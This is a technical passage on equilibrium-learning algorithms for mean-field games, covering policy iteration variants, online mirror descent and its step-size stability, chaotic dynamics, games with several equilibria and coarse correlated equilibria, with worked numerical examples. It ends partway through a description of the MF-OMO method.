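For finite games, Magnino and colleagues define *smoothed policy iteration* as policy iteration that averages only the mean field, with a constant weight or the weight 1/(k+1). In a one-shot game, the constant weight gives damped fixed-point iteration and the weight 1/(k+1) gives fictitious play, so a program should again return the policy that corresponds to the averaged mean field. In a longer game, the method evaluates the latest greedy policy, which may lag behind the best response. With the weight 1/(k+1), the average moves more and more slowly, so the policy can catch up.

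### Boltzmann policy iteration

*Boltzmann policy iteration* replaces the greedy policy in the improvement step with a softmax of the latest Q-function. This makes the policy respond smoothly to the mean field but prevents it from settling on the best action. For example, suppose a one-shot game has no interaction, and its two actions have rewards 1 and 0. At a temperature of 1, the first round produces a policy that plays the better action 73% of the time. The Q-values never change, so the policy doesn't either, and its exploitability stays at 0.27.

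The loss adds up over time. If players face the same choice at each of 100 steps, the exploitability is 27. Because the method evaluates the softmax policy itself, the loss can also distort earlier decisions. Suppose a player can take a reward of 0.8 immediately or go through a door and then choose between rewards of 1 and 0. The door is better because the player can then earn 1. But at a temperature of 1, the softmax policy earns only 0.73 on average behind the door, so its Q-function gives the door a lower value than the immediate reward. Boltzmann iteration applies the softmax to the optimal Q-function instead, which gives the door its correct value of 1.

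As with Boltzmann iteration, lowering the temperature reduces the bias but brings back the flipping. In the congestion game, the softmax response has a slope of −1/(2τ) at the even split, so Boltzmann policy iteration converges only for τ above about 1/2. At τ = 1/2, the policy in the game with payoffs 1 and 0 still has an exploitability of 0.12. Online mirror descent removes the bias by applying the softmax to the sum of the Q-functions from all rounds.

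### When to use it

Policy iteration is a good choice when evaluating a policy takes much less computation than finding a best response and players react weakly or smoothly to the crowd. These conditions are typical of continuous-time games with substantial noise or a short horizon. In a two-dimensional example of Laurière, Song and Tang, 30 rounds of policy iteration took 57 seconds, while 30 rounds of repeated best response took 77 seconds. The two methods converged in a similar number of rounds, 29 and 27 respectively.

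Policy iteration can also help in large stationary games with a discount factor close to 1, where finding a best response may take hundreds of sweeps. It has no advantage over repeated best response in a finite-horizon game with a known model. In a finite game whose equilibrium mixes actions, the unsmoothed method cannot converge to the equilibrium because the greedy policy changes abruptly.

The policy changes during a run show whether the interaction is weak enough for policy iteration to converge. Near a smooth equilibrium, the ratio of the sizes of successive changes settles at a constant, which is κ on the circle. If this ratio is below 1, the run converges, and the ratio gives an estimate of how many more rounds it needs. If the ratio is above 1 and the changes alternate in sign, averaging with a weight of about 2/(2 + κ) should stop the oscillation. If it is above 1 and the changes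 keep the same sign, the run is moving away from the equilibrium, and averaging only slows this down.

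## Online mirror descent

Online mirror descent applies the softmax to the sum of the Q-functions from all rounds so far, so the bias of Boltzmann policy iteration shrinks as the sum grows. Arkadi Nemirovsky and David Yudin introduced mirror descent as an optimisation method around 1980. Saeed Hadikhanloo applied it to continuous-time mean-field games in 2017, and Perolat and colleagues applied it to finite ones.

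### The algorithm

Start with a table Yₜ(s, a) of zeros, which corresponds to the uniformly random policy π⁰. Round k = 0, 1, 2, … has four steps:

1. Compute the mean field μᵏ = M(πᵏ) with one forward sweep.
2. Compute the Q-function Qᵏ of πᵏ against μᵏ with one backward sweep that averages over the actions of πᵏ.
3. Replace Y with Y + ηQᵏ, where η > 0 is the *step size*.
4. Let πᵏ⁺¹(a | s) be proportional to exp(Y(s, a)) at every time and state.

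The algorithm outputs its latest policy, so no averaging is needed. Guo and Laurière also include a temperature τ in step 4, but only the ratio η/τ affects the run, so we can set τ = 1.

Steps 3 and 4 together make πᵏ⁺¹(a | s) proportional to πᵏ(a | s) exp(ηQᵏ(s, a)). In this form the method is also known as *multiplicative weights*. A program should still store Y rather than the probabilities, because a probability that rounds to zero stays at zero under this update.

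Online mirror descent never computes a best response. As with policy iteration, this saves time mainly in stationary games with a discount factor near 1, or when a program has to learn Q-functions from simulated play. The method also needs less memory than fictitious play. In the implementation of Perolat and colleagues, fictitious play stores two policies and two distributions, while online mirror descent stores one table of sums and one distribution.

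### What the running sum changes

In a one-shot game without interaction whose two actions have rewards 1 and 0, Boltzmann policy iteration at a temperature of 1 stays at an exploitability of 0.27. Online mirror descent with η = 1 has the same policy after one round, but the difference between the two actions' summed rewards keeps growing, so exploitability falls to 0.007 after five rounds and 0.00005 after ten.

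After k rounds, Y is ηk times the average of the past Q-functions. The policy is therefore a softmax of that average at temperature 1/(ηk), so the temperature falls without a separate schedule.

The sum also retains Q-values from early, worse policies. In the earlier example, the player can take 0.8 immediately or go through a door and then choose between 1 and 0. With η = 1, the value of the door in the first five rounds is 0.5, 0.73, 0.88, 0.95 and 0.98, as the policy behind the door improves. The door has the higher Q-value from the third round, but its sum exceeds that of the immediate reward only after the fifth. In a long game, such delays can accumulate from the last decision back to the first.

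### Where the softmax comes from

At each time and state, the new policy is the distribution p over actions that maximises

Σ p(a) Y(a) − Σ p(a) log p(a).

The second term is the entropy of p. At the maximum, the derivative Y(a) − log p(a) − 1 must be the same for all actions, so p(a) is proportional to exp(Y(a)). Without the entropy term, the maximiser would put all its mass on the action with the largest sum, and the policy would jump whenever that action changed. The entropy is at most log n for n actions, so it matters less as the differences between the sums grow.

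There is an equivalent description of a single round. The policy πᵏ⁺¹ maximises

η Σ p(a) Qᵏ(a) − Σ p(a) log [p(a) / πᵏ(a)],

where the second sum is the Kullback–Leibler divergence from πᵏ to p. Each round moves towards actions that are better at the moment and pays a price for moving far. Policy iteration is the limit of an infinite step size, where moving costs nothing.

"Mirror" refers to the two sets of variables, Y and the probabilities. The method updates Y by addition, and the softmax maps the result back to probabilities. "Online" means that the rewards may change between rounds, as they do here because the population moves. In a one-shot potential game, the rewards are the derivative of F, so the method is a form of gradient ascent on F.

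### Why it converges in continuous time

Perolat and colleagues prove convergence for the limit of very small steps. Write u for the continuous counterpart of ηk, to keep it apart from the time steps t of the game. In a one-shot game, the policy π is also the mean field, and the sums change at the rate

dY(a)/du = r(a, π).

Since log π(a) = Y(a) − log Σ exp(Y(c)), differentiating gives

d log π(a)/du = r(a, π) − Σ π(c) r(c, π), with the sum over all c.

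An action gains probability if it earns more than the population's average. Now let π* be an equilibrium, and measure the distance to it by

H = Σ π*(a) log [π*(a) / π(a)].

This is the Kullback–Leibler divergence from π to π*. It is never negative, and it is zero only at π = π*. Because π* is fixed,

dH/du = −Σ π*(a) d log π(a)/du = Σ [π(a) − π*(a)] r(a, π).

Adding and subtracting r(a, π*) splits this into two sums:

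dH/du = Σ [π(a) − π*(a)] [r(a, π) − r(a, π*)] + Σ [π(a) − π*(a)] r(a, π*).

The first sum is the one in the monotonicity condition, so it is negative in a strictly monotone game unless π = π*. The second is what a player gains by switching to π when everyone else follows π*, which cannot be positive because π* is an equilibrium. So H falls whenever π differs from π*.

It remains to show that H falls to zero. If π stayed at least some fixed distance from π*, dH/du would stay below some negative constant and H would eventually become negative, which is impossible. The policy must therefore come arbitrarily close to π*, where H is close to zero. Since H never rises, the policy then stays close to π*.

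In the congestion game we can solve the equation. If y is the log-odds of L, then dy/du = −tanh(y/2), so sinh(y/2) shrinks in proportion to exp(−u/2). The population approaches the even split at an exponential rate without crossing it.

The argument does not prove convergence when the game is only weakly monotone, because both sums can be zero away from equilibrium. In balanced rock-paper-scissors, for example, the policy circles the equilibrium while H stays constant.

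### The general theorem

For longer games, Perolat and colleagues weight the divergence in each state by how many players are there at equilibrium:

H = Σ μ*ₜ(s) π*ₜ(a | s) log [π*ₜ(a | s) / πₜ(a | s)], with the sum over all t, s and a.

The same differentiation gives

dH/du = Σ μ*ₜ(s) [πₜ(a | s) − π*ₜ(a | s)] Qₜ(s, a) = J(π; M(π)) − J(π*; M(π)).

The second equality is the identity behind policy improvement, with π as the old policy and π* as the new one. Like the uniqueness proof, this step requires transitions that do not depend on the crowd. Splitting the result as before,

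dH/du = [J(π; M(π*)) − J(π*; M(π*))] + D(π, π*),

where D is the combination of four expected rewards that tests for monotonicity. The first bracket is never positive because π* is an equilibrium policy, and D is never positive in a weakly monotone game.

By the theorem, the policies converge to the set of equilibria if D(π, π′) is negative whenever π and π′ produce different state distributions, and zero otherwise. Rewards that depend on the crowd only through the state distribution can meet this condition, but not the stricter one in the paper's definition of strict monotonicity. The weaker condition suffices because, if dH/du = 0, π produces the same mean field as π* and earns as much against it, so π is itself an equilibrium policy. The theorem also covers several interacting populations and common noise.

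Because of the weights, states that nobody visits at equilibrium do not count in H, so the method may choose poor actions in them. The theorem also gives no convergence rate, and Perolat and colleagues note that their proof of the 1/t rate for fictitious play does not carry over to online mirror descent.

### Experiments at scale

Perolat and colleagues ran the discrete algorithm on much larger games than earlier work had solved. They count a position as a separate state at each time step and under each history of common noise.

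| Game | States | State-action pairs | Memory, mirror descent | Memory, fictitious play |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random games | 2,000 to 20,000 | 20,000 to 400,000 | 84 to 229 kB | 168 to 458 kB |
| Four populations chasing each other, large version | 800 million | 3.2 billion | 73 GB | 146 GB |
| Building evacuation | 8 billion | 56 billion | 0.21 TB | 0.42 TB |
| Crowd following a moving point | 273 billion | 1.09 trillion | 5 TB | 10 TB |

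In the random games, players earn a random reward that depends on their state, minus the logarithm of the share of players in that state. Over five random draws per setting, online mirror descent converged faster than fictitious play and damped fixed-point iteration, provided the step size suited the game. A step size of 0.1 worked throughout, but a step size of 1 was sometimes unstable. Adding states slowed all the methods, but it slowed mirror descent much less.

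The building has 20 floors of 200 × 200 cells, with two staircases in opposite corners of each floor, and the evacuation lasts 10,000 steps. Players earn 10 per step on the ground floor and dislike crowds. Under the computed policy they spread out on the way to the stairs instead of all taking the shortest path. Exploitability again fell fastest with mirror descent.

The size of that lead is hard to interpret. The paper gives fictitious play's weight in round k as α/(2 + k) and reports α = 10⁻⁵ for the building. With those values, the best responses of the first 1,000 rounds would together have a weight below 0.0001, so the average would barely move from its starting point. The random games are better evidence because the paper compares several step sizes there. For the moving point, the paper compares online mirror descent with fictitious play on a smaller version of the game.

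Guo and Laurière's independent runs gave similar results. In their concert room example, mirror descent with a step size of 0.1 had the lowest final exploitability of the methods they tested.

### The step size

Most failures of online mirror descent in monotone games come from steps that are too large. The proof above shows how large is too large. With a finite step, H changes by η times its continuous-time derivative plus an extra term, which for small reward differences is about

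½η² × (variance of the rewards under the current policy).

This term is positive whenever the actions in use earn different rewards. It comes from the curvature of log Σ exp(Y(c)), which normalises the softmax, so it arises even in a game whose rewards never change. In the congestion game, let the mass on L be 1/2 + d. The derivative of H is −2d², and the variance of the rewards is d². One round therefore changes H by about −2ηd² + ½η²d², which is negative only if η < 4.

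The exact recursion confirms this. The log-odds y of L follow

y′ = y − η tanh(y/2),

and near the even split each round multiplies y by 1 − η/2. The table starts from a mass of 0.9 on L.

| Round | η = 0.5 | η = 2 | η = 3.5 | η = 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.900 | 0.900 | 0.900 | 0.900 |
| 1 | 0.858 | 0.645 | 0.354 | 0.015 |
| 2 | 0.808 | 0.504 | 0.604 | 0.972 |
| 3 | 0.756 | 0.500 | 0.424 | 0.018 |
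| 4 | 0.706 | 0.500 | 0.556 | 0.976 |
| 5 | 0.661 | 0.500 | 0.458 | 0.020 |

With η = 2 the factor 1 − η/2 is zero, and three rounds give six correct digits. With η = 3.5 the mass overshoots every time but still converges. With η = 8 it ends up jumping between about 0.98 and 0.02, and the exploitability is 0.94 in every round, almost as bad as with repeated best response.

The limit of 4 is specific to this game. If players choose among n equally good routes instead of two, each round multiplies a small deviation by 1 − η/n, and the limit is 2n. Multiplying all rewards by ten divides the limit by ten. A long horizon also lowers the limit, because Q-values add up the rewards of all remaining steps. This explains why Perolat and colleagues used a step size of 10⁻⁴ for the building. They capped the reward for avoiding crowds at 40 per step, so Q-values could reach 50 × 10,000 = 500,000.

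A reasonable first guess for the step size is one divided by the range of the Q-values. If the changes in the policy alternate in sign and do not shrink, the step is too large, and halving it should help. In cyclic games without strict monotonicity, nothing offsets the error from taking finite steps, so no constant step size works.

### From cycles to chaos

Uneven congestion games can behave worse than the symmetric one. Take the version with a doubled penalty on R, where r(L) = −x and r(R) = −2(1 − x), and the equilibrium is x = 2/3. The log-odds follow

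y′ = y + η(2 − 3x),

and the equilibrium is stable for η < 3. At η = 4, the mass on L alternates between 0.95 and 0.38. This cycle becomes unstable near η = 4.2, and longer patterns follow. At η = 8, a run from the uniform policy settles into a cycle of three rounds, with masses of 0.02, almost 1, and 0.98.

Tien-Yien Li and James Yorke proved in 1975 that a continuous map of an interval with a cycle of length three also has cycles of every length, and uncountably many starting points from which it never settles into any cycle. This is one standard definition of chaos. A typical run of such a map need not look random, and the run from the uniform policy at η = 8 does not.

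Perolat and colleagues mention that the discrete dynamics can be chaotic even in simple games, and cite two works on congestion. *The route to chaos in routing games* (Chotibut, Falniowski, Misiurewicz and Piliouras, 2019) studies multiplicative weights on two routes whose costs grow linearly with traffic. More traffic raises the costs, which has the same effect as a larger step. If the equilibrium is an even split, the dynamics change from a stable point to a cycle of length two and become no more complex as traffic grows. For any other split, enough traffic leads to Li-Yorke chaos.

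*Multiplicative weights update with constant step-size in congestion games* (Palaiopanos, Panageas and Piliouras, 2017) compares two update rules for a finite number of players. Multiplying each option's probability by 1 − ε × cost always leads to an equilibrium. Multiplying it by (1 − ε)^cost can produce cycles or chaos, even with two players and two options. The second rule is online mirror descent with step size η = −log(1 − ε), which grows without limit as ε approaches 1. The first rule limits how large ε can be, because 1 − ε × cost must stay positive.

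Averaging rescues the answer in these linear games. Adding up the recursion for the uneven game over K rounds gives

y(K) − y(0) = η Σ (2 − 3x), with the sum over the K rounds.

The log-odds stay bounded, so the average of x converges to 2/3 at a rate of 1/K, even in a chaotic run. Chotibut and colleagues prove the same result for their routing games. A user can recover the equilibrium from the averaged mean field, but the population does badly during the run. In the symmetric game at η = 8, players earn −0.96 per round on average instead of −0.5.

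### Rates without regularisation

The inequality for H also gives a rate for averages in longer games, and for it weak monotonicity is enough. Let B be the range of the Q-values in any one state. The extra term in each round is at most η²B²/8 per time step, and everything else in the argument works for any fixed policy π′ in place of π*. The divergence from the uniform policy is at most (T + 1) log n at the start and cannot be negative at the end. Adding up K rounds therefore shows that

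average over k of [J(π′; M(πᵏ)) − J(πᵏ; M(πᵏ))] ≤ (T + 1) [log n / (ηK) + ηB²/8].

So no fixed policy would have done much better than the run. If the game is weakly monotone, its rewards are linear in the mean field and its transitions do not depend on the mean field, the right-hand side also bounds the exploitability of the policy averaged with the same occupancy weights as in fictitious play. This is because the population's total reward is then concave in its state-action flow, so the total reward of the averaged flow is at least the average of the total rewards across rounds. Over K rounds, the constant step size √(8 log n / K) / B minimizes the bound, which becomes (T + 1) B √(log n / (2K)).

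For nonlinear rewards, the same calculation bounds a different quantity, the *Minty gap*, which is the most that any policy π′ could gain over the average policy when the whole population follows π′. *Primal–Dual Kullback–Leibler Mirror-Prox for Dynamic Mean Field Games* proves that a refined method, *mirror-prox*, reduces this gap at a rate of 1/K under Lasry–Lions monotonicity. Mirror-prox takes a trial step, evaluates the rewards there, and uses them for the actual step from the original point. Each iteration reweights the state-action distribution exponentially and solves a linear equation to correct it, so it again needs no best response. For the equilibrium conditions themselves, the corrected average has a guarantee of order 1/√K.

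### Rates for regularised games

Most other discrete-time results add an entropy bonus to the reward, as in regularised fixed-point iteration. Write λ for the weight of the bonus. The natural update is then

πᵏ⁺¹(a | s) proportional to πᵏ(a | s)^(1 − λη) exp(ηQᵏ(s, a)),

where Qᵏ includes the entropy bonuses of later steps. The exponent 1 − λη makes the method gradually forget old Q-functions.

Without the exponent, the update moves away from the regularised equilibrium, because Q(s, a) − λ log π(a | s) is the same for all actions there, so the Q-values differ. In the game with rewards 1 and 0 and λ = 1, the regularised equilibrium plays the better action 73% of the time. With η = 1, this update reaches that policy after one round and then continues towards 100%. Zhang, Tan and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Regularized Monotone Graphon Mean-Field Games*, observed the same pattern on a version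 of the beach game, where the update's exploitability first fell and then rose.

The forgetting also produces the rate. In a monotone game whose transitions do not depend on the crowd, the divergence H from the regularised equilibrium satisfies, for some constant C,

Hᵏ⁺¹ ≤ (1 − λη) Hᵏ + Cη².

With a constant step size, H shrinks geometrically until it reaches a floor of about Cη/λ. A smaller step size lowers the floor but makes H shrink more slowly.

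Zhang and colleagues use a constant step of order 1/√K and mix a small share of the uniform policy into each update. For strictly monotone games, they prove that the average policy's divergence H from the equilibrium falls like 1/√K, up to logarithmic factors. This was the first rate for a discrete-time method that assumed monotonicity without contraction or a potential. Their theorem covers *graphon* games, in which players differ in how strongly they affect one another, and which include ordinary mean-field games. They average action probabilities with equal weights, which is usually a mistake but is harmless here. Because H is convex in the policy and uses the equilibrium's own state weights, the average policy's divergence is at most the mean divergence over the rounds. If the Q-functions are estimated from data, reaching a divergence of ε takes on the order of 1/ε⁴ episodes of play.

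*Last-iterate Convergence in Regularized Graphon Mean Field Game* (Dong, Wang and Yu, 2025) proves convergence rates for the latest policy instead of the average. With exact Q-functions and a step size of 1/k in round k, the stated bound on H is of order 1/(λk). If players see only the costs of the states and actions they visit, the rate is k^(−1/4), and it is k^(−1/5) when the method approximates transitions by a linear model.

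The first of these results needs a correction. With steps of 1/k, the recursion above yields a rate of 1/k only if λ is larger than 1. For smaller λ it yields k^(−λ), because the steps shrink too quickly for early errors to decay at the 1/k rate. At λ = 0.1, ten times the accuracy would take 10¹⁰ times as many rounds. A step size of 2/(λ(k + 1)) restores the 1/k rate, with H ≤ 4C/(λ²k).

Dong and colleagues tested mirror descent with a constant step size of 0.1 on four small games, including a beach game with 10 states and 3 actions. Mirror descent performed about as well as fictitious play on two of the four.

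Regularisation does not make large steps safe. In the symmetric congestion game, the regularised update multiplies a small deviation by 1 − η(λ + 1/2), so at λ = 1 the deviation shrinks only if the step size η is below 4/3, compared with 4 without regularisation.

### Strong regularisation and stationary games

A different result allows arbitrarily large steps. Yardim, Cayci and colleagues (2022), in *Policy Mirror Ascent for Efficient and Independent Learning in Mean Field Games*, study stationary discounted games and penalise the squared distance between the old and new action probabilities instead of the Kullback–Leibler divergence. They show that one round multiplies the distance between two policies by less than

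L/ρ + 1/(ηρ),

where ρ measures how strongly concave the regulariser is, and L how strongly the Q-values react to a change in the policy, both directly and through the population. If ρ > L, any step size above 1/(ρ − L) makes the round a contraction, and the latest policy converges geometrically. Here the regulariser already keeps the response smooth, so small steps only slow the method down.

The result is biased, as with Boltzmann iteration at a high temperature. Lowering ρ reduces the bias but eventually destroys the contraction. The proof also assumes that the population settles to a unique stable distribution under each policy.

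In exchange, the method can learn from a single run of N players, without resetting the population to chosen distributions. After about 1/ε² time steps, up to logarithmic factors, the expected distance to the regularised equilibrium policy is at most ε plus an error of order 1/√N. Each player can also learn from only their own observations, but the bound on the number of time steps is then larger.

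*Trust-region* methods limit how far each update may move the policy, as the divergence term does in mirror descent. *Finite-Sample Convergence Bounds for Trust Region Policy Optimization in Mean-Field Games* (2025) analyses such a method for finite-state games in which players maximise their long-run average reward, and gives guarantees for learning from a finite number of samples.

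## Coordination games and several equilibria

When a game has several equilibria, a run can converge perfectly and still return the wrong one. In the coordination game, where x is the mass on L, the rewards are 2x for L and 1 − x for R. Suppose 30% of the players start on L. Then L earns 0.6 and R earns 0.7, and all three methods shift players towards R:

- Policy iteration moves everyone to R in the first round, because in a one-shot game it is the same as repeated best response.
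- In fictitious play, the best response is R in every round, so the average mass on L after round k is 0.3/(k+1).
- In online mirror descent, the log-odds y of L follow y′ = y + η(3x − 1), which falls in every round.

The table gives the mass on L, with the exploitability in brackets.

| Round | Policy iteration | Fictitious play | Mirror descent, η = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.300 (0.030) | 0.300 (0.030) | 0.300 (0.030) |
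| 1 | 0 (0) | 0.150 (0.083) | 0.279 (0.045) |
| 3 | 0 (0) | 0.075 (0.058) | 0.203 (0.079) |
| 5 | 0 (0) | 0.050 (0.043) | 0.090 (0.066) |
| 10 | 0 (0) | 0.027 (0.025) | 0.001 (0.001) |

All three runs end with everyone on R, where each player earns 1. Each would earn 2 if everyone were on L. Exploitability is still zero on R because it measures how much one player could gain by switching alone, and a player who switches to L alone earns nothing.

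### The dividing point

The reward of L exceeds that of R by 3x − 1. If more than a third of the players start on L, every method moves towards L, and if fewer do, every method moves towards R. The step size affects only the speed. An equilibrium's *basin of attraction* is the set of starting points from which a method reaches it. Here the basin of L includes the uniform policy, which is the usual starting point, so a program that starts there finds the better equilibrium.

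That outcome is luck, because it depends on the payoff of R. If R gives 1.5 whatever the others do, players who all choose L still get 2 each, but the dividing point is now x = 3/4, and a uniform start leads to R.

The mixed equilibrium at x = 1/3 is unstable. If slightly more than a third of the players are on L, then L has the higher payoff and more players switch to it. Near this equilibrium, each round of mirror descent multiplies a small deviation by 1 + 2η/3, compared with 1 − η/2 in the congestion game. A smaller step only slows the population's move away from the equilibrium.

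Slow departure from the mixed equilibrium can look like convergence. If x starts 0.0001 below 1/3, exploitability starts at about 0.0001 and, with η = 0.1, takes about 36 rounds to reach 0.001. A program that stops when exploitability is below 0.001 would return the mixed equilibrium, whose payoff is only 2/3. Moving 1% of the mass to another action and continuing the run can catch this.

### Damping and temperature

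Guo and Laurière show that damping does not help. In their herding game, a share p of the players chooses action 1, which pays a + βp, and the other action pays a + β(1 − p). The softmax response to p has slope β/(2τ) at the even split, so one damped round with weight α multiplies a small deviation by

1 + α(β/(2τ) − 1).

If β > 2τ, this factor exceeds 1 for every α > 0. With β = 1 and τ = 0.1, it is 1.4 at α = 0.1 and 1.04 at α = 0.01. If β < 2τ, the even split is stable and is the only fixed point. A temperature above β/2 therefore leads the population to the even split, where the payoff is a + β/2, compared with a + β at either pure equilibrium.

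In the asymmetric test game, the temperature also moves the dividing point. Boltzmann iteration replaces x with the softmax response to x. The dividing point is x ≈ 0.306 at τ = 0.1 and x ≈ 0.266 at τ = 0.2, so a run from x = 0.3 ends near R at the lower temperature and near L at the higher one. Above τ ≈ 0.32, only the fixed point near L remains. At τ = 0.5, a run from 0.3 passes through 0.450, 0.668, 0.882 and 0.964, and fictitious play started from the last of these values converges to L.

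This trick does not generally find the best equilibrium. A high temperature pulls the population towards an even split, and gradually lowering the temperature leads to the equilibrium on the same side of the dividing point as the even split. John Harsanyi and Reinhard Selten called this equilibrium *risk-dominant*. In the version where R always gives a payoff of 1.5, it is R.

### Basins that depend on the method

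With two actions, the three methods share the same dividing point, but with three they need not. Muller, Elie and colleagues (2022), in *Learning Correlated Equilibria in Mean-Field Games*, use this game:

r(A) = μ(A) + μ(C)

r(B) = μ(B)

r(C) = μ(A) + μ(C) − 0.05

Suppose 1% of the players start on A, 49% on B and 50% on C. The best response is A, which earns 0.51, so fictitious play and policy iteration converge to everyone on A. Mirror descent instead ends with everyone on B. Most players who are not on B are on C, which earns 0.46 compared with B's 0.49, so B gains share at the expense of C. With η = 1, B has 50.8% of the players after two rounds and is the best action from then on.

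In a variant, Muller and colleagues made C's handicap proportional to the mass on B and mapped where runs from many starting points ended. Mirror descent converged to B when more than half of the players started there. From other starts it usually reached a mixture of A and C that varied with the starting point, because A and C give the same reward once B is empty. A version of fictitious play reached A from those starts.

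### What theory guarantees

Strict equilibria attract all three methods from nearby starting points. An equilibrium is *strict* if its policy is the only best response to its own mean field, at every time and state. If rewards and transitions vary continuously with the mean field, the same policy is also the only best response to every nearby mean field. Near such an equilibrium, each round of fictitious play adds more of the equilibrium mean field to the average. Policy iteration reaches the equilibrium in one round from a nearby policy, and mirror descent shifts probability towards the equilibrium actions in every state. This argument doesn't require monotonicity or a potential. In the test game, everyone on L and everyone on R are both strict equilibria.

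An equilibrium that mixes actions is never strict, and continuous-time games need a different argument. Ariela Briani and Pierre Cardaliaguet call an equilibrium stable if the linearised equations have only the zero solution. In *Stable solutions in potential mean field game systems* (2016), they prove that stable equilibria are isolated, that potential games have them, and that learning procedures that start near a stable equilibrium converge to it.

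In a finite game, the methods may not converge to an equilibrium even if it is isolated. The mixed equilibrium at x = 1/3 is isolated, but it repels every method because the potential F has a minimum there. *Fictitious Play for Mean Field Games with Optimal Stopping* (2023) has a consistent result for potential games in which players decide when to stop. Every limit point of fictitious play that meets a regularity condition is a local minimiser of the potential, which corresponds to a local maximiser here because the paper uses costs instead of rewards.

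### Herding games

Zeng, Bhatt and colleagues (2025), in *Learning in Herding Mean Field Games*, identify a class of games that can have several equilibria and still allow a convergence rate. A game is *κ-herding* if, for some constant C > 0 and all policies π and π′,

J(π; M(π)) − J(π′; M(π′)) ≤ C [J(π; M(π)) − J(π′; M(π))] + κ ‖π − π′‖.

The left side is how much more the population earns when everyone follows π instead of π′. The bracket is how much more one player earns with π than with π′ while everyone else follows π. A game is *fully herding* if κ = 0.

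The definition implies that the best collective outcome of a fully herding game is an equilibrium. Let π be the policy that gives the population the highest reward when everyone follows it. Then the left side is never negative, so the bracket isn't either, and no single player can gain by leaving π. The converse does not hold, because the even split in the congestion game is also both the best collective outcome and an equilibrium.

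The test game is fully herding with C = 2. For masses x and x′ on L, the left side of the condition is (x − x′)(3x + 3x′ − 2) and the bracket is (x − x′)(3x − 1), so the right side exceeds the left by 3(x − x′)².

Zeng and colleagues use an *actor-critic* algorithm, which learns a policy and its value function together, and they estimate the mean field from the same long simulated run. For players who maximise their long-run average reward in a fully herding game, they prove that the error shrinks like k^(−1/4) after k samples, up to logarithmic factors. The theorem guarantees convergence to an equilibrium, but not necessarily to a good one. At x = 0.3 in the test game, a player earns more by moving towards R, so a method that follows this incentive also ends at R.

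For κ > 0, the method reaches an approximate equilibrium with an error of order √κ. Every game with Lipschitz rewards and transitions is κ-herding for some κ, but κ can be so large that this error bound is of little use.

In one example from Zeng and colleagues, transitions depend on the population distribution μ. Players in state s₀ can try to move to state s₁, which gives a reward of 1, and succeed with probability μ(s₁)/(1 + μ(s₁)). Players in s₁ return to s₀ with probability 1/2. If everyone in s₀ tries to move, the population can settle with one third of the players in s₁. If s₁ is empty, every attempt fails, so everyone staying in s₀ is also an equilibrium, with a reward of 0, although Zeng and colleagues state that trying to move is always optimal in s₀. The policy "always try to move" has two stationary mean fields, which violates their assumption that each policy produces only one.

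### Coarse correlated equilibria

A weaker solution concept makes it possible to prove convergence without monotonicity. Imagine a mediator who draws a recommendation for the whole population from a distribution that everyone knows, and then tells each player which policy to follow. The distribution is a *coarse correlated equilibrium* if no player can gain on average by committing to a fixed policy before hearing the recommendation. Formally, for every policy π′,

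E[J(π′; μ)] ≤ E[J(π; μ)],

where the expectation is over the mediator's draws, π is the player's recommended policy, and μ is the mean field that results when everyone follows the recommendations.

In the test game, the mediator could flip a coin and send everyone to L or everyone to R. A player who follows the recommendation earns 1.5 on average, while one who always plays L earns 1 and one who always plays R earns 0.5.

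A learning run provides such a mediator, which picks one of the run's rounds at random and tells everyone to use that round's policy. Muller and colleagues call this the *empirical play* of the run. A player who always uses π′ instead gains J(π′; M(πᵏ)) − J(πᵏ; M(πᵏ)) on average over the rounds. For mirror descent, the bound on this average does not use monotonicity, so with small enough steps the empirical play approaches the set of coarse correlated equilibria. In continuous time, Muller and colleagues prove a rate of 1/t.

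They state this for all games in their framework, including games whose transitions depend on the crowd. The calculation behind the discrete bound does not extend to those games, because it weights each state by how often π′ visits it, and the terms cancel across rounds only if these weights stay the same. When transitions depend on the crowd, it is safer to measure the average gain directly.

Muller and colleagues analyse a variant of fictitious play called *joint fictitious play*, which responds to the average of the rewards under all past mean fields. The usual method responds to the rewards at the average mean field, and they leave open whether it has the same property. Their proof for the variant uses the best response's reward in each round, but the variant returns the averaged policies, so the proof does not quite cover its output.

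The concept allows a mediator to recommend strictly dominated actions. In the three-action game above, A always yields 0.05 more than C. Suppose the mediator sends everyone to C with probability 0.95 and to B with probability 0.05. Following the recommendation yields 0.95 × 0.95 + 0.05 = 0.9525 on average, while always playing A yields 0.95. A player who opts out in advance earns less because they miss the rounds on B, even though anyone told to play C would do better with A. The stricter notion of *correlated equilibrium* rules this out by letting players deviate after they hear the recommendation. Muller and colleagues also prove that mirror descent and joint fictitious play eventually stop using strictly dominated actions.

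The second weakness is that players need the mediator. Without one, if the coin flip in the test game is replaced by its average, half the players choose L and the exploitability is 0.25. When transitions depend on the crowd, there may be no policy that produces the averaged mean field. In monotone games with rewards affine in the mean field, averaging does yield an equilibrium whenever the averaged policy exists.

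### The two-beach-bar game

Magnino and colleagues include a game with several equilibria in their benchmark. Players live on a line of seven places, numbered 0 to 6, with bars at places 2 and 4. A player's reward falls by c₁ per move and by c₂ per step of distance to the nearest bar, and rises by α times the share of players in the same place. With α = 60, c₂ = 15 and c₁ = 0.5, mirror descent found a different equilibrium from particle swarm optimisation, which moves a set of candidate policies towards the least exploitable ones found so far. Particle swarm optimisation reached an exploitability of about 10⁻⁵ on this game with only 50 candidates, so low exploitability alone does not show whether other equilibria exist.

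When α is much larger than c₂ and c₂ much larger than c₁, the game has at least seven equilibria, but the paper says it has exactly two, with everyone at one bar or the other. If everyone is at place 3 and there is no random movement, a player who stays earns 60 − 15 = 45 per step, while a player alone at a bar earns nothing. The same reasoning applies to all seven places. In these equilibria, players earn 60 per step at the bars, 45 at places 1, 3 and 5, and 30 at the ends. The two methods together can have found at most two of them.

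The benchmark also has a "Coordination Game", but this is the contractive two-state game, in which players dislike crowds, so it does not test coordination. If the penalty for switching is large enough, staying is always best and the game has a single equilibrium. Success on this game is no evidence that a method can handle several equilibria.

### Minimising an equilibrium residual

*MF-OMO*, short for mean-field occupation measure optimisation, works without best responses. It turns the definition of equilibrium into a function that is zero exactly at equilibria and minimises that function. Guo and Laurière present it with three sets of variables: the state-action distributions ρₜ(s, a), values vₜ(s), and nonnegative losses zₜ(s, a). The function is the sum of three terms:

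1. The squared error in the forward equation for ρ.
2. The squared error in the equations zₜ(s, a) = vₜ(s) − rₜ(s, a, ρₜ) − Σ Pₜ(s′ | s, a, ρₜ) vₜ₊₁(s′), with the sum over s′. At the last step, the sum is absent.
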